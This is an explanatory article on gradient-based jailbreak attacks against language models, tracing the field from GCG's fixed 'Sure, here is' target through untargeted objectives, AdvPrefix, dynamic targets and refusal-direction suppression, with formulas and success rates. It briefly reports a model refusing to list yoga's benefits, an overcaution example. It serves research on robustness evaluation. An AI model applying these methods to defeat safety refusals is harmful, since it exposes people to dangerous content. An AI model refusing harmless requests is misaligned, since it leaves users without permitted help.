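# Untargeted gradient-based jailbreaks of language models

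## What an untargeted jailbreak is

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce content it was trained to refuse. People write many jailbreaks by hand, using role-play or invented scenarios. For a gradient-based jailbreak, a program uses optimisation instead. It adds tokens to a request that the model refuses, then uses the model's gradients to find changes to those tokens that make the model more likely to answer. When the added tokens come at the end of the request, they are called an adversarial suffix.

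A gradient-based jailbreak optimises a measure of how close a model is to answering a harmful request, and attacks differ mainly in the measure they use. A target-string attack maximises the probability of a response text that the attacker fixes in advance, usually an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is". An untargeted attack seeks an unsafe response without fixing its wording. Developers and auditors treat failed attacks as evidence that a model is robust, but a target-string attack can fail simply because the model would hardly ever write the target text.

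### From a prompt to a distribution over responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

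If a model assigns "I" a probability of 0.9 as the first token and "cannot" a probability of 0.8 after it, the response begins "I cannot" with probability 0.72. Multiplying token probabilities this way gives every possible response a probability, so a prompt fixes a distribution over responses. Software decodes a text from this distribution by either sampling each token according to its probability or taking the most probable token at each step. The second method produces the greedy response, which is the same on every run.

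Refusal training changes this distribution by fine-tuning the model, for instance with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model using people's preferences between responses. This often gives the model what *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls refusal mechanisms, by which it identifies a request as harmful and declines it. In the formula, probability moves from answers to refusals. Some always stays on the answers, because the function that turns a model's raw outputs into probabilities never returns exactly zero. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged and searches for a different x that makes the unsafe answers likely again.

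White-box access means access to a model's weights, and so to its gradients, while black-box access is limited to the model's inputs and outputs. Anyone can have white-box access to an open-weight model. For a closed model, the developer has it, as do any auditors the developer lets in. Researchers deliberately assume that the attacker has this much access. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), the main reason is to test a system against worst-case adversaries. Even so, a failed attack is only weak evidence that a model is robust. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, pointed out that attacks only establish an upper bound on robustness, which may be useless if the attacks are weak.

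Attacks in which another language model writes or rewrites the prompts also work without a target string, but they don't use gradients. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classes them as black-box.

### Why text is hard to optimise

A gradient gives, for each number in the input, the rate at which the loss (the quantity the attacker wants to lower) would change if that number changed slightly. This is directly useful for images, because an attacker can raise a pixel's brightness from 0.50 to 0.51 and still have an image. Text can't be adjusted in small steps like this, because there are no intermediate values between tokens. Trying every combination is also infeasible, since a suffix of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁴⁷ forms.

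The usual way around this uses how a model takes in a token. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C. The model represents each as a one-hot vector, with a one in the token's own place and zeros elsewhere, so A is (1, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0) and C is (0, 0, 1). It then multiplies this vector by a table of learned values, the embeddings. A real embedding is a long list of numbers, but suppose each one here is a single number, with 2 for A, 5 for B and −1 for C. If a position in the suffix holds A, the rest of the network receives 1×2 + 0×5 + 0×(−1) = 2.

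The same arithmetic works when the entries are not zeros and ones. The vector (0.9, 0.1, 0) gives 2.3, which the network can process even though no token has that embedding. To take gradients, the attack treats entries that can only be 0 or 1 as if they could be anything in between. This is called the one-hot relaxation. Suppose the loss is 3.0 with A in place, and its slope with respect to the embedding is −0.2. The gradient for the three entries is the slope times each embedding, or (−0.4, −1.0, 0.2). Swapping A for B should change the loss by −1.0 − (−0.4) = −0.6, and swapping A for C should change it by +0.6, so B looks like the better choice.

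The gradient's estimate may be wrong, because a slope is accurate only near the point where the attacker measured it, and the step from A to B is a long one. When the program puts B in and runs the model, the loss might be 3.1, which is worse than before. Attacks on text therefore tend to use the gradient to shortlist promising swaps and then test them by running the model. GCG, the best-known attack of this family, works this way. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

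### Any wrong label, or one chosen wrong label

The words "targeted" and "untargeted" come from image classification. Given a picture of a cat, a targeted attack looks for a barely altered picture x′ that the classifier gives one particular wrong label t, such as "truck", so that C(x′) = t. An untargeted attack needs only a label other than "cat", so that C(x′) ≠ "cat". The untargeted task is easier, since any altered picture labeled "truck" also meets the untargeted goal. Carlini and Wagner treated an untargeted attack as an efficient but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on every wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original picture.

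A language model that answers in free text has no list of labels, so someone has to define what counts as a wrong label. If every possible response is its own label, an untargeted attack succeeds whenever the response changes, even if the model only rewords its refusal. With just two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", there is only one wrong label to aim for, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of adversarial machine learning, noted this about intrusion detection, where most problems have two classes and the target is "already implied".

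Jailbreak research uses "untargeted" in a sense that falls between these readings. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) represents unsafe responses as a set within all the responses a model could give. A common attack picks one string from that set and searches for a prompt that produces it. An untargeted attack accepts any string in the set, so its target is the whole set.

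The boundary of that region depends on the request. An untargeted attack on an image classifier counts as a success even if the error is trivial. *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (2021) gives the example of a German shepherd classified as a Doberman, and prefers targeted attacks partly for that reason. A jailbreak has to do more than prevent a refusal, because a model that responds to a request for forbidden instructions with random text, a joke or an insult has not answered the request. An untargeted jailbreak therefore leaves the wording of the response open, but the response must be unsafe and relevant to what the user asked.

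Keeping the request in the prompt does not guarantee that the response will address it. Zou and colleagues observed that a suffix could override the request with one for a joke, which would make "Sure" more likely but produce nothing harmful. An untargeted attack has a similar problem if it measures harm from the response alone, because a suffix might then steer the model towards other unsafe text that is easier to elicit. The measure therefore needs to take the original request into account.

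Another difference from the image case is that a targeted jailbreak can produce its target output and still fail. A targeted attack on an image classifier succeeds by definition when the classifier outputs the target label, but a phrase like "Sure, here is" is harmless in itself and only stands in for the unsafe text that the attacker hopes will follow.

### The two objectives

Written side by side, with t for the fixed string and h(y) for a number between 0 and 1 that rates how unsafe a response y is as an answer to the request, the objectives are:

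Target string: choose x to maximise P(t | x)

Untargeted: choose x to maximise the sum of P(y | x) × h(y) over all responses y

The untargeted formula is essentially the one in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025). It gives the average rating of the model's responses to the prompt. If the ratings are well calibrated, so that, for example, seven in ten responses rated 0.7 are unsafe, this average equals the probability that the response is unsafe. *NonTextual Target Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a slightly different version, which rates only the response the model actually returns and limits the search to prompts close to the original request.

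Invented figures for two prompts show how far the objectives can part ways.

| Response | h | Probability under prompt 1 | Probability under prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, here is", then harmless text | 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| "Sure, here is", then an unsafe answer | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Unsafe answer with another opening | 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

A target-string attack scores prompt 1 at 0.65 and prompt 2 at 0.15, so it keeps prompt 1. But prompt 2 is more likely to produce an unsafe response, with a probability of 0.55 compared with 0.10 for prompt 1.

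The untargeted objective fits the attacker's purpose much better, but it arrived late because it is harder to differentiate than a targeted one. In a targeted attack, the attacker knows the target string t beforehand, so the model doesn't have to generate anything. A program can pass the prompt and t through the model together, read off the probability of each token in t, and compute the gradient with respect to the one-hot vectors of the suffix.

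An unsafe response, by contrast, has to be decoded before anything can rate it. Suppose the model's first token will be "Sorry" with probability 0.52 or "First" with probability 0.48, and that the software decodes greedily. A slightly better suffix changes the probabilities to 0.51 and 0.49. The model still produces the same refusal, beginning with "Sorry", and the rating stays the same, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction. Once "First" becomes more likely, the whole response can change at once and the rating jumps. As a function of the relaxed suffix, the rating is therefore flat almost everywhere and has no gradient at the jumps. Huang and colleagues name this non-differentiability as the main obstacle to their objective.

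Averaging the rating over all responses smooths out its steps, because each P(y | x) changes gradually with the relaxed prompt. But there are too many responses for any computer to list, so an attack has to either estimate the average from a few samples or replace the rating with a differentiable substitute, whose gradient may not point in the same direction.

### Scoring models, judges and success rates

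A scoring model is a classifier that runs inside an attack and rates how unsafe a response is, which gives the ratings h(y). A judge is a classifier or language model used after the attack has finished to determine whether it succeeded. Target-string attacks need only a judge, but most untargeted attacks need both. If one classifier does both jobs, the result is suspect, because an optimiser that works against a classifier will exploit its mistakes as readily as the attacked model's weaknesses. Mazeika and colleagues found several earlier papers that evaluated their attacks on the same metric the attacks had optimised, and they recommend held-out classifiers for this reason.

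Early judges were crude. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), following Zou and colleagues, counted an attack as a success if the response contained none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Like an untargeted attack on an image classifier, which succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, this test accepts anything except a listed phrase, including nonsense. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 to compare the response with the behaviour requested. Their judge counts an attack as a success if the model did what was asked or clearly tried to, so a harmful program that would not run still counts. This tests the model's safeguards separately from its competence, though judges of this kind also make errors.

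Papers on jailbreaks often use two collections of test requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with their attack, has 500 harmful strings that an attack must make the model reproduce exactly and 500 harmful instructions for which any attempt to comply counts as a success. HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve images, and a standard procedure for testing and judging.

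The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests for which a judge finds an unsafe response. HarmBench computes it on greedy responses, so each prompt is tried only once. ASR at k samples is the share of requests for which the judge finds at least one of k sampled responses unsafe, and it can be far higher. For example, a prompt might get a refusal as its greedy response but an unsafe response in 10% of samples. It fails under greedy decoding, but with eight samples the chance of at least one unsafe response is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%.

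Published comparisons sometimes mix the two ways of counting. Zou and colleagues drew eight responses per prompt from Google's PaLM-2 and counted a success if any of them complied. For the GPT and Claude models, they used settings meant to give one deterministic response. They report success rates of 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude 2, and some of that gap may come from the difference in counting.

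## 2019 to 2023: how a fixed opening became the standard target

The first gradient-based attacks on text generators came before chatbots that refuse requests, and they did not aim at "Sure, here is". In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short token sequences that push a model towards a chosen output whatever text they accompany. Most of the paper deals with models that pick from a few labels, where the target is easy to state. One model was trained to classify whether a sentence follows from another, and adding a single word made it label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions.

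The text generator GPT-2 was harder to fit into this scheme. A good language model continues each user's input grammatically, so no single continuation could serve as the target for every input. Wallace and colleagues aimed instead at a set of texts with similar content, in this case racist statements. They minimised this loss, averaged over target texts y and user inputs u:

Σᵢ log(1 − P(yᵢ | trigger, u, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

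Each term in the loss falls as the model gives more probability to the next token of a target text. Nobody can list every racist text, so the researchers first used a collection of tweets as targets. They later found that thirty handwritten statements worked about as well, even when the optimisation included no user inputs.

This resembles an untargeted objective, but the attackers chose every text in the set in advance. The loss rewards triggers that make those thirty statements more likely, even if GPT-2 would never phrase the content that way. The resulting trigger made GPT-2 continue harmless inputs with racist text. The attack was not yet a jailbreak, however, because GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse.

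### ARCA and the open output

Some experiments in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) used no target texts. The auditor writes a function φ(x, o), called the auditing objective, which scores how well a prompt x and an output o show some behaviour, such as a harmless prompt leading to a toxic output. The paper's algorithm, ARCA, searches over x and o together for a high-scoring pair in which o is the model's greedy response to x.

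Greedy decoding is not differentiable, so the condition on o blocks the use of gradients. One way out would be to search over prompts alone and score whatever the model returned. Jones and colleagues decided against this because the search could then improve the output only indirectly, through the prompt, which is especially hard when the behaviour is rare. They replaced the condition with a reward for making the output likely:

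choose x and o to maximise φ(x, o) + λ log P(o | x)

The number λ sets the weight of the reward. If P(o | x) is above 0.5, o is the greedy response, since every token in it has a probability above 0.5. Much lower probabilities were often enough in practice.

Suppose λ is 1 and two outputs, A and B, differ in one token. For the current prompt, A has a score of −0.1 and a log probability of −6, for a total of −6.1. B has a slightly worse score of −0.5 but a log probability of −2, for a total of −2.5. ARCA can switch from A to B and then look for a prompt that makes B even more likely. An attack with A as its fixed target would have to keep optimizing for A.

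ARCA changes one token at a time, in the prompt or the output, and uses gradients to shortlist replacements. For an output token, the gradient of log P(o | x) reflects only how the token affects the probability of the text after it, so the gradient is zero for the last token. To include how likely the token itself is, ARCA computes that probability exactly.

Jones and colleagues used ARCA with and without a fixed output. In some experiments, they chose the output beforehand, such as the name of a US senator, and searched for a prompt that would produce it. This is a target-string attack, the only use of ARCA that Yi and colleagues describe in their survey. In other experiments, they searched for any pair of a non-toxic prompt and a toxic output. ARCA reliably found such pairs for GPT-2 and the larger open model GPT-J, while AutoPrompt, an earlier gradient-guided method without ARCA's correction,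 never did.

ARCA was an early attack without a fixed output, although it was tested on models with no refusal training and produced outputs only a few tokens long. It also needed a way to rate those outputs. When Jones and colleagues put neural toxicity classifiers into the objective, the optimiser found text that fooled the classifier without showing the behaviour they wanted. They instead rated each token separately and counted an output as toxic if at least one of its tokens had a toxicity probability above 0.5.

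The optimisers of the time were also weak. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) tested ARCA on harder cases, and it failed in nearly 90% of them. It still failed most of the time when given ten times as many tokens to control.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in July 2023, returned to a fixed target and worked far better. The target was an opening that agrees and then repeats the request, along the lines of "Sure, here is how to …". They decided against a complete harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and others might be more likely under the model than the one the attacker picked. A complete answer would also tie the suffix to one request, when they wanted suffixes that worked on many. They decided against a single token, such as "Sure", because a suffix could produce it by changing the subject.

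People who wrote jailbreaks by hand already used this idea. *Jailbroken* (2023) calls it prefix injection, where the prompt tells the model to begin its response with a harmless-looking phrase. The paper hypothesises that the model complies partly because training penalises it for refusing harmless instructions. Simply asking for the phrase had little effect in tests by Zou and colleagues, though. An instruction to start with "Sure, here's" raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 8.0% to 13.1%, and the rate stayed at zero on Claude and PaLM-2.

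GCG makes the opening likely through optimisation instead. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the opening t:

L(x) = −log P(t | x) = −Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the opening has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.072 and the loss is 2.63. Raising the first probability to 0.5 would reduce the loss to 1.02, while raising the other two to 1 would reduce it only to 2.30. When a model is very likely to refuse, most of the loss can come from the first token.

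In each round, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist tokens for every position in the suffix. It draws a random sample of single-token swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each altered prompt and keeps the swap with the lowest actual loss for the next round. AutoPrompt works in nearly the same way, except that it picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there. With the same number of model runs per round, GCG got Meta's Llama 2 chat model to reproduce a given harmful string exactly for 57% of strings, compared with 3% for AutoPrompt.

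Zou and colleagues searched for one suffix that would work on many requests by adding up the losses for 25 requests, each with its own opening. The resulting suffix worked on 98% of 100 new requests for Vicuna, an open chat model, and on 84% for Llama 2. Suffixes optimised on open models also worked on closed ones. When a request counted as broken if any of several suffixes succeeded, the success rates were 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4 according to the paper's results table, but 87.9% and 53.6% according to its text. These results are for the models of early 2023.

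As the loss on the open models fell, the attacks transferred to the closed models more often at first and then less often. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting to the models they had optimised on.

### Why the opening worked

A fixed opening was appealing partly because its loss has a usable gradient and can be computed without generating responses. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) report in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that attacks like GCG typically take more than 100,000 model calls. The search would need many times more computation if each call meant generating and rating a full response. An attacker can also build the opening from the request, without needing a harmful answer to copy.

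Several later attacks kept this target and changed the optimiser. Geisler and colleagues let each position in the suffix hold a mixture of tokens and adjusted the mixtures by projected gradient descent, which matched GCG's results with as little as a tenth of the computation. *COLD-Attack* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) added random noise to the gradient steps and combined GCG's loss with terms for qualities such as fluency.

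Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that a compliant opening can lead to a harmful answer because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. On 330 harmful requests, the Llama 2 chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When they forced the base version of Llama 2, which has no safety training, to begin its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training could make a model look safe by changing little more than how its responses start.

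To see whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, token by token, on a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they move apart:

KL = Σᵥ P_chat(v) log [P_chat(v) / P_base(v)]

The sum runs over every token v that could come next. For example, if the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, while the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 1.15. The divergence is zero at any position where both models give the same probabilities. For Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models predicted its next tokens much as the base models did.

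In the most direct test, Qi and colleagues began a chat model's response with the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue. As they supplied more tokens, the rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%.

They trace the pattern to how developers train models. People who write example responses rarely write one that begins to comply and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model receives rewards for its own responses. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that training could correct.

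Two later papers look for the cause in the training gradients. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they depend on less preceding text. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), a refusal that has begun is already so likely to continue that training on its later tokens barely changes the model. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described the safety training of current models as shallow, but for this it cited Qi and colleagues, whose measurements come from much older models. Some developers of defences now train models to refuse even after a compliant start.

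### From a likely opening to a harmful answer

Zou and colleagues expected that a model for which the compliant opening was the most likely response would probably go on to give the harmful answer. Splitting the probability of an unsafe response into two parts shows what this assumes:

P(unsafe | x) = P(t | x) × P(unsafe | x, t) + P(not t | x) × P(unsafe | x, not t)

A target-string attack raises P(t | x), the probability of the opening. It relies on P(unsafe | x, t), the chance that a response with this opening is unsafe, staying high as the suffix changes. Its objective also excludes unsafe answers that open differently. In the earlier example with invented figures, about 8% of the responses with the opening were unsafe under prompt 1, and 67% under prompt 2.

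The experiments by Qi and colleagues only partly support the assumption. They supplied the beginning of an actual harmful answer, which gives a model more to continue from than "Sure, here is" does. The requests also had no optimised suffix, and such a suffix might have drawn the model away from the request.

Results from early 2024 showed that responses without a refusal did not always answer the request. Guo and colleagues ran GCG on 50 requests from AdvBench. On Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model, every response passed a check for refusal phrases, but GPT-4 judged that only 42% carried out the request. For Llama 2, the figures were 90% and 68%. The objective may not explain the whole gap, because their version of GCG stopped as soon as the response contained no listed refusal phrase, and a longer search might have done better.

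A later test shows the same problem on newer models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) used GCG to look for one suffix that would work across many requests. Two Qwen2.5 models complied but wrote about unrelated subjects such as fitness tips, and their harmfulness scores stayed below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 scored about 0.28. In their 2025 paper on REINFORCE, Geisler and colleagues call the affirmative objective inconsistent because improving it does not always make the attack stronger.

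## 2024 to 2025: loosening the fixed target

Papers from 2024 and 2025 describe three problems with using a fixed opening as the attack's target. The model may produce the opening and then answer harmlessly. The opening may be a phrase that the particular model rarely uses. The attack also never searches for unsafe answers that start differently. Most remedies proposed in those years kept some kind of target but loosened part of it.

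### Three faults in the fixed opening

Geisler and colleagues' paper on REINFORCE gives a clear example of a response that opens compliantly but is otherwise harmless. Using GCG, they found a suffix that gave Google's Gemma 1.1 a more than 60% chance of starting with the affirmative opening. This was close to ideal by the attack's measure, but the rest of the response was harmless and read almost as mockery of the request.

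To see how often this happens, *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) ran GCG on four chat models and labelled 800 responses by hand. An attack counted as successful only if the response was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. About 90% of attacks failed on each model. Llama 2 mostly refused, whereas Gemma 2 rarely refused outright and instead gave incomplete or unfaithful responses. An incomplete response might repeat the request and stop, while one unfaithful response turned a violent request into gardening tips.

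Lowering the loss further did not solve this. Refusals became rarer, but incomplete and unfaithful responses replaced them, and more than 80% of attacks still failed. Zhu and colleagues then skipped the optimiser and wrote the opening into the model's response themselves, which reduces the loss to zero. The models stopped refusing outright, but the success rate was not much higher.

The search is also harder when the target is a phrase the model rarely uses. Llama 3 typically starts a response with "Here" rather than "Sure", and when Zhu and colleagues removed "Sure" from the target, GCG reached lower losses and higher success rates on that model. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared GCG's loss on its target with the loss on Llama 3's own responses to harmless requests, which ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 over the first ten tokens. GCG's loss stayed well above this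 range even after the model had started giving unsafe answers in its own words, and GCG continued to optimise for the target phrasing.

Zhu and colleagues treat the fixed opening as a proxy for the full set of unsafe responses, which is too large to optimise over directly. The proxy leaves out every unsafe response that starts differently.

The choice of target matters for audits because developers know which phrase most attacks use. Geisler and colleagues expect developers to prioritize blocking responses that open with it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that some already train models to avoid the standard openings or to correct themselves after producing them. Such a model could resist every attack that aims for "Sure, here is" and still give unsafe answers that start with other words.

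### Openings the model would use

AdvPrefix, the method from Zhu and colleagues, chooses openings separately for each model and request. It looks for openings that usually lead to a complete unsafe answer and are already fairly likely before the attack. To test a candidate, the program places it at the start of the model's response, samples several completions and counts how many a judge finds harmful. Longer openings tend to do better on this test but are less likely before the attack, so the method scores candidates by a weighted sum of the two criteria. The candidates come from versions of the models fine-tuned not to refuse.

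An attack can then aim for any opening in a chosen set T:

choose x to minimise −log Σ P(t | x), summed over the openings t in T

If a prompt already makes the model answer every time, and the model begins with each of two openings half the time, targeting only one opening gives a loss of 0.69, so the optimiser keeps changing a prompt that already works. The loss falls to zero when the target set includes both openings, because their probabilities add up to 1.

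The new openings raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 16% to 70%, and from 14% to 80% when the attack optimised the whole prompt instead of adding a suffix to the request. Longer suffixes, which give the optimiser more tokens to adjust, added 9 to 15 percentage points with the new openings. They made little difference on the three newer models with the standard opening, an objective that can reward harmless responses, and success there stayed between 9% and 17%.

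Zhu and colleagues used the same judge to choose openings and to score the attacks, which could have inflated the gains. However, the attacks also improved when scored by three other judges. About a third of Gemma 2's responses were still unfaithful. The researchers note that no response contained materially harmful information that was unavailable on the internet.

Yang and colleagues kept a target text but changed how the attack gets the model to write it. They split GCG's loss into parts and argue that two are superfluous. One arises because the target differs from the unsafe response the model would actually give. The other comes from the later tokens of the target, where small differences don't matter. For example, Llama 3 tends to put "Step 1" in bold after a blank line, while Llama 2 writes it in plain text on the next line. If the target uses one format, the loss penalises an answer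 in the other, even if both are equally harmful.

Their attack therefore includes the target text in the prompt to guide how the response starts, and computes the loss only on the first few tokens of that text. They optimised one prompt on 20 requests and tested it on 200. On Llama 3, the average success rate rose from 31.5% to 85.2%. When they used the Llama 3 prompts on seven other models, the average rose from 18.4% to 50.3%. Most of that increase came from weakly defended models such as Vicuna, where success rose from 17.8% to 88.2%. On GPT-4, it rose from 5.8% to 13.5%.

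Tests of each change on its own support stating the target in the prompt more strongly than ignoring the later tokens. Stating the target alone raised average success on other models to 44.8%, whereas ignoring the later tokens alone lowered it to 14.1%. Once the prompt stated the target, ignoring the later tokens raised success on Llama 3 itself from 51.0% to 85.2%, but on Llama 2 it lowered success slightly, from 81.7% to 77.8%. Zou and colleagues had found that just asking for a compliant phrase did little, so the instruction seems to need optimised tokens alongside it. The method loosens the loss more than the target, since the attacker still writes the opening in advance.

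Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, went further and let the model supply the target. They object that even AdvPrefix's openings stay the same once the search begins, although each change to the suffix alters which responses are likely. Their attack works in rounds:

1. It samples several responses to the current prompt.
2. A scoring model rates each for harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and the absence of a refusal.
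3. Among the responses above a set level of harmfulness, the attack takes the one with the best overall score, r\*, as its target.
4. It adjusts the suffix to minimise −log P(r\* | x), divided by the number of tokens in r\*, and then starts again with new samples.

Each round uses the same loss as a target-string attack, but the attack as a whole counts as untargeted because nobody fixes the wording in advance. The target is a response that the model has just produced, so it is usually much more likely than a phrase written by the attacker. The scoring model has also checked it for relevance.

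The attack depends on finding an unsafe response to use as its target. If only one response in a thousand is harmful enough, 30 samples have about a 3% chance of including one. The attack draws more samples when it finds no suitable target, and it lengthens the suffix when it has a target but can't reach it.

Xiu and colleagues report success on every request they tested across 40 open models. On the four models where they compared attacks, the strongest earlier methods averaged 53.2%. But they measured success with a scorer that rates nearly the same qualities as the one that chose the targets, and the attack allowed more effort on difficult requests. The 100% figure is therefore weaker evidence about the models than it seems, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the target.

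### Suppressing refusal

Some attacks try to prevent a refusal instead of, or as well as, asking for agreement. Refusals are easier to describe in advance because models tend to word them in a few predictable ways, while unsafe answers vary widely. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, kept GCG's affirmative opening and added a penalty for refusal phrases:

L(x) = L_opening(x) + α × L_refusal(x)

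The penalty has weight α. L_refusal sums −log(1 − p) over each position in the response where a listed phrase such as "sorry, I cannot" could occur, where p is the probability the model gives to tokens of that phrase. Wallace and colleagues had used the same expression with the opposite sign to make their target texts more likely.

Minimising log p would also discourage refusals, but log p has no lower limit. Cutting p from 0.01 to 0.0001 would reduce it by 4.6, so the optimiser could lower the loss a lot by making an already unlikely phrase even less likely. The same change reduces −log(1 − p) by only 0.01.

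Zhou and colleagues also wanted the first tokens of the opening to count for more in the loss. If the first of ten tokens has a probability of 0.1 and the others 0.99, the average loss is only 0.24, yet the model starts some other way about nine times in ten. They introduced weights that fall from nearly 1 for the first token to 0.5 for the last. In their printed formula, the weights multiply the probabilities inside the logarithm, so they only add a constant to the loss and can't affect the search. To have the intended effect, they would have to multiply each token's loss.

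The attack beat GCG by 3 to 35 percentage points on every combination of five models and three sets of requests when the HarmBench classifier was the judge. These figures are not comparable with those from AdvPrefix, because Zhu and colleagues used a stricter judge and a different selection of AdvBench requests. They report success rates of no more than 16% for suffix attacks, while Zhou and colleagues report 59% for ordinary GCG on Llama 3 on AdvBench requests. The suffixes from *Don't Say No* also worked on GPT-3.5 when it had no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), but failed on the GPT-4, Claude and Gemini models.

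A list of phrases describes a refusal only by its wording. Later attacks used a sign of refusal inside the model, following a finding by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Arditi and colleagues recorded the activations just after the instruction in the prompt, for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and subtracted one average from the other:

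r = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

They did this at several positions and in every layer, then kept the one difference that worked best in tests on further instructions. They call it the refusal direction. To remove it from an activation a, they subtracted the part of a that points along it:

a′ = a − (r̂ · a) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length one, and r̂ · a measures how far a extends in that direction. Suppose each activation had just two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r would be (2, 0), r̂ would be (1, 0), and removing the direction would turn an activation of (2.5, 0.7) into (0, 0.7).

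In 13 open chat models, removing one direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding it had the reverse effect, and one Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous. Removing a direction changes the model's computation rather than its input, so it is not a jailbreak in the sense used here. But Arditi and colleagues also found that adversarial suffixes suppress the same direction, which suggests an objective for a jailbreak:

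choose x to minimise r̂ · h(x)

Here, h(x) is the activation at a chosen layer and position after the model has processed the prompt. The objective has a usable gradient, and it requires no response text because the model computes h(x) before generating anything. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) supports the idea that the refusal signal appears early. In three models, a simple linear classifier could predict refusal from the early-to-middle layers.

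An attack can add this objective to GCG's loss or use it alone. One attack in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) uses a closely related measure as its only objective. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) applies refusal suppression to suffixes meant to work across requests and models. Their earlier workshop paper, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2024), reports success rates of 76% on GPT-4o and 48% on o1-preview, an early reasoning model, although the researchers had no access to either model's weights.

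Adversarial suffixes may transfer between models partly because different models represent refusal in similar ways. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several properties of suffixes and found that how far a suffix shifts a model's activations away from the refusal direction was most strongly linked to its success on other models.

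Even so, a prompt could move the activations away from the refusal direction and leave the model writing about something other than what was requested. The direction may also depend on how developers train the model to refuse. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that training with more varied refusal openings can spread refusal over more directions and weaken attacks that remove only one direction.

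### Passing a classifier's gradient through the response

*Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) dropped the target text altogether in January 2024, before most of these methods appeared. Red teaming means looking for inputs that make a model misbehave. In this method, the model generates a response and a safety classifier estimates the probability that the response is safe. The attack then changes the prompt to lower that probability, without requiring any particular wording in the response.

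The obstacle is the jump described earlier, where a small change in the prompt shifts the model's probabilities but leaves the response and its rating unchanged. Wichers and colleagues got around it with the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the choice of a single token with a weighted mixture of tokens. It adds random noise gᵢ, drawn from a distribution called the Gumbel distribution, to the log probability of each token i and then computes the weights:

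wᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

Choosing the token with the largest log pᵢ + gᵢ would be equivalent to sampling from the model. The weights approximate that choice, and the temperature τ controls how closely.

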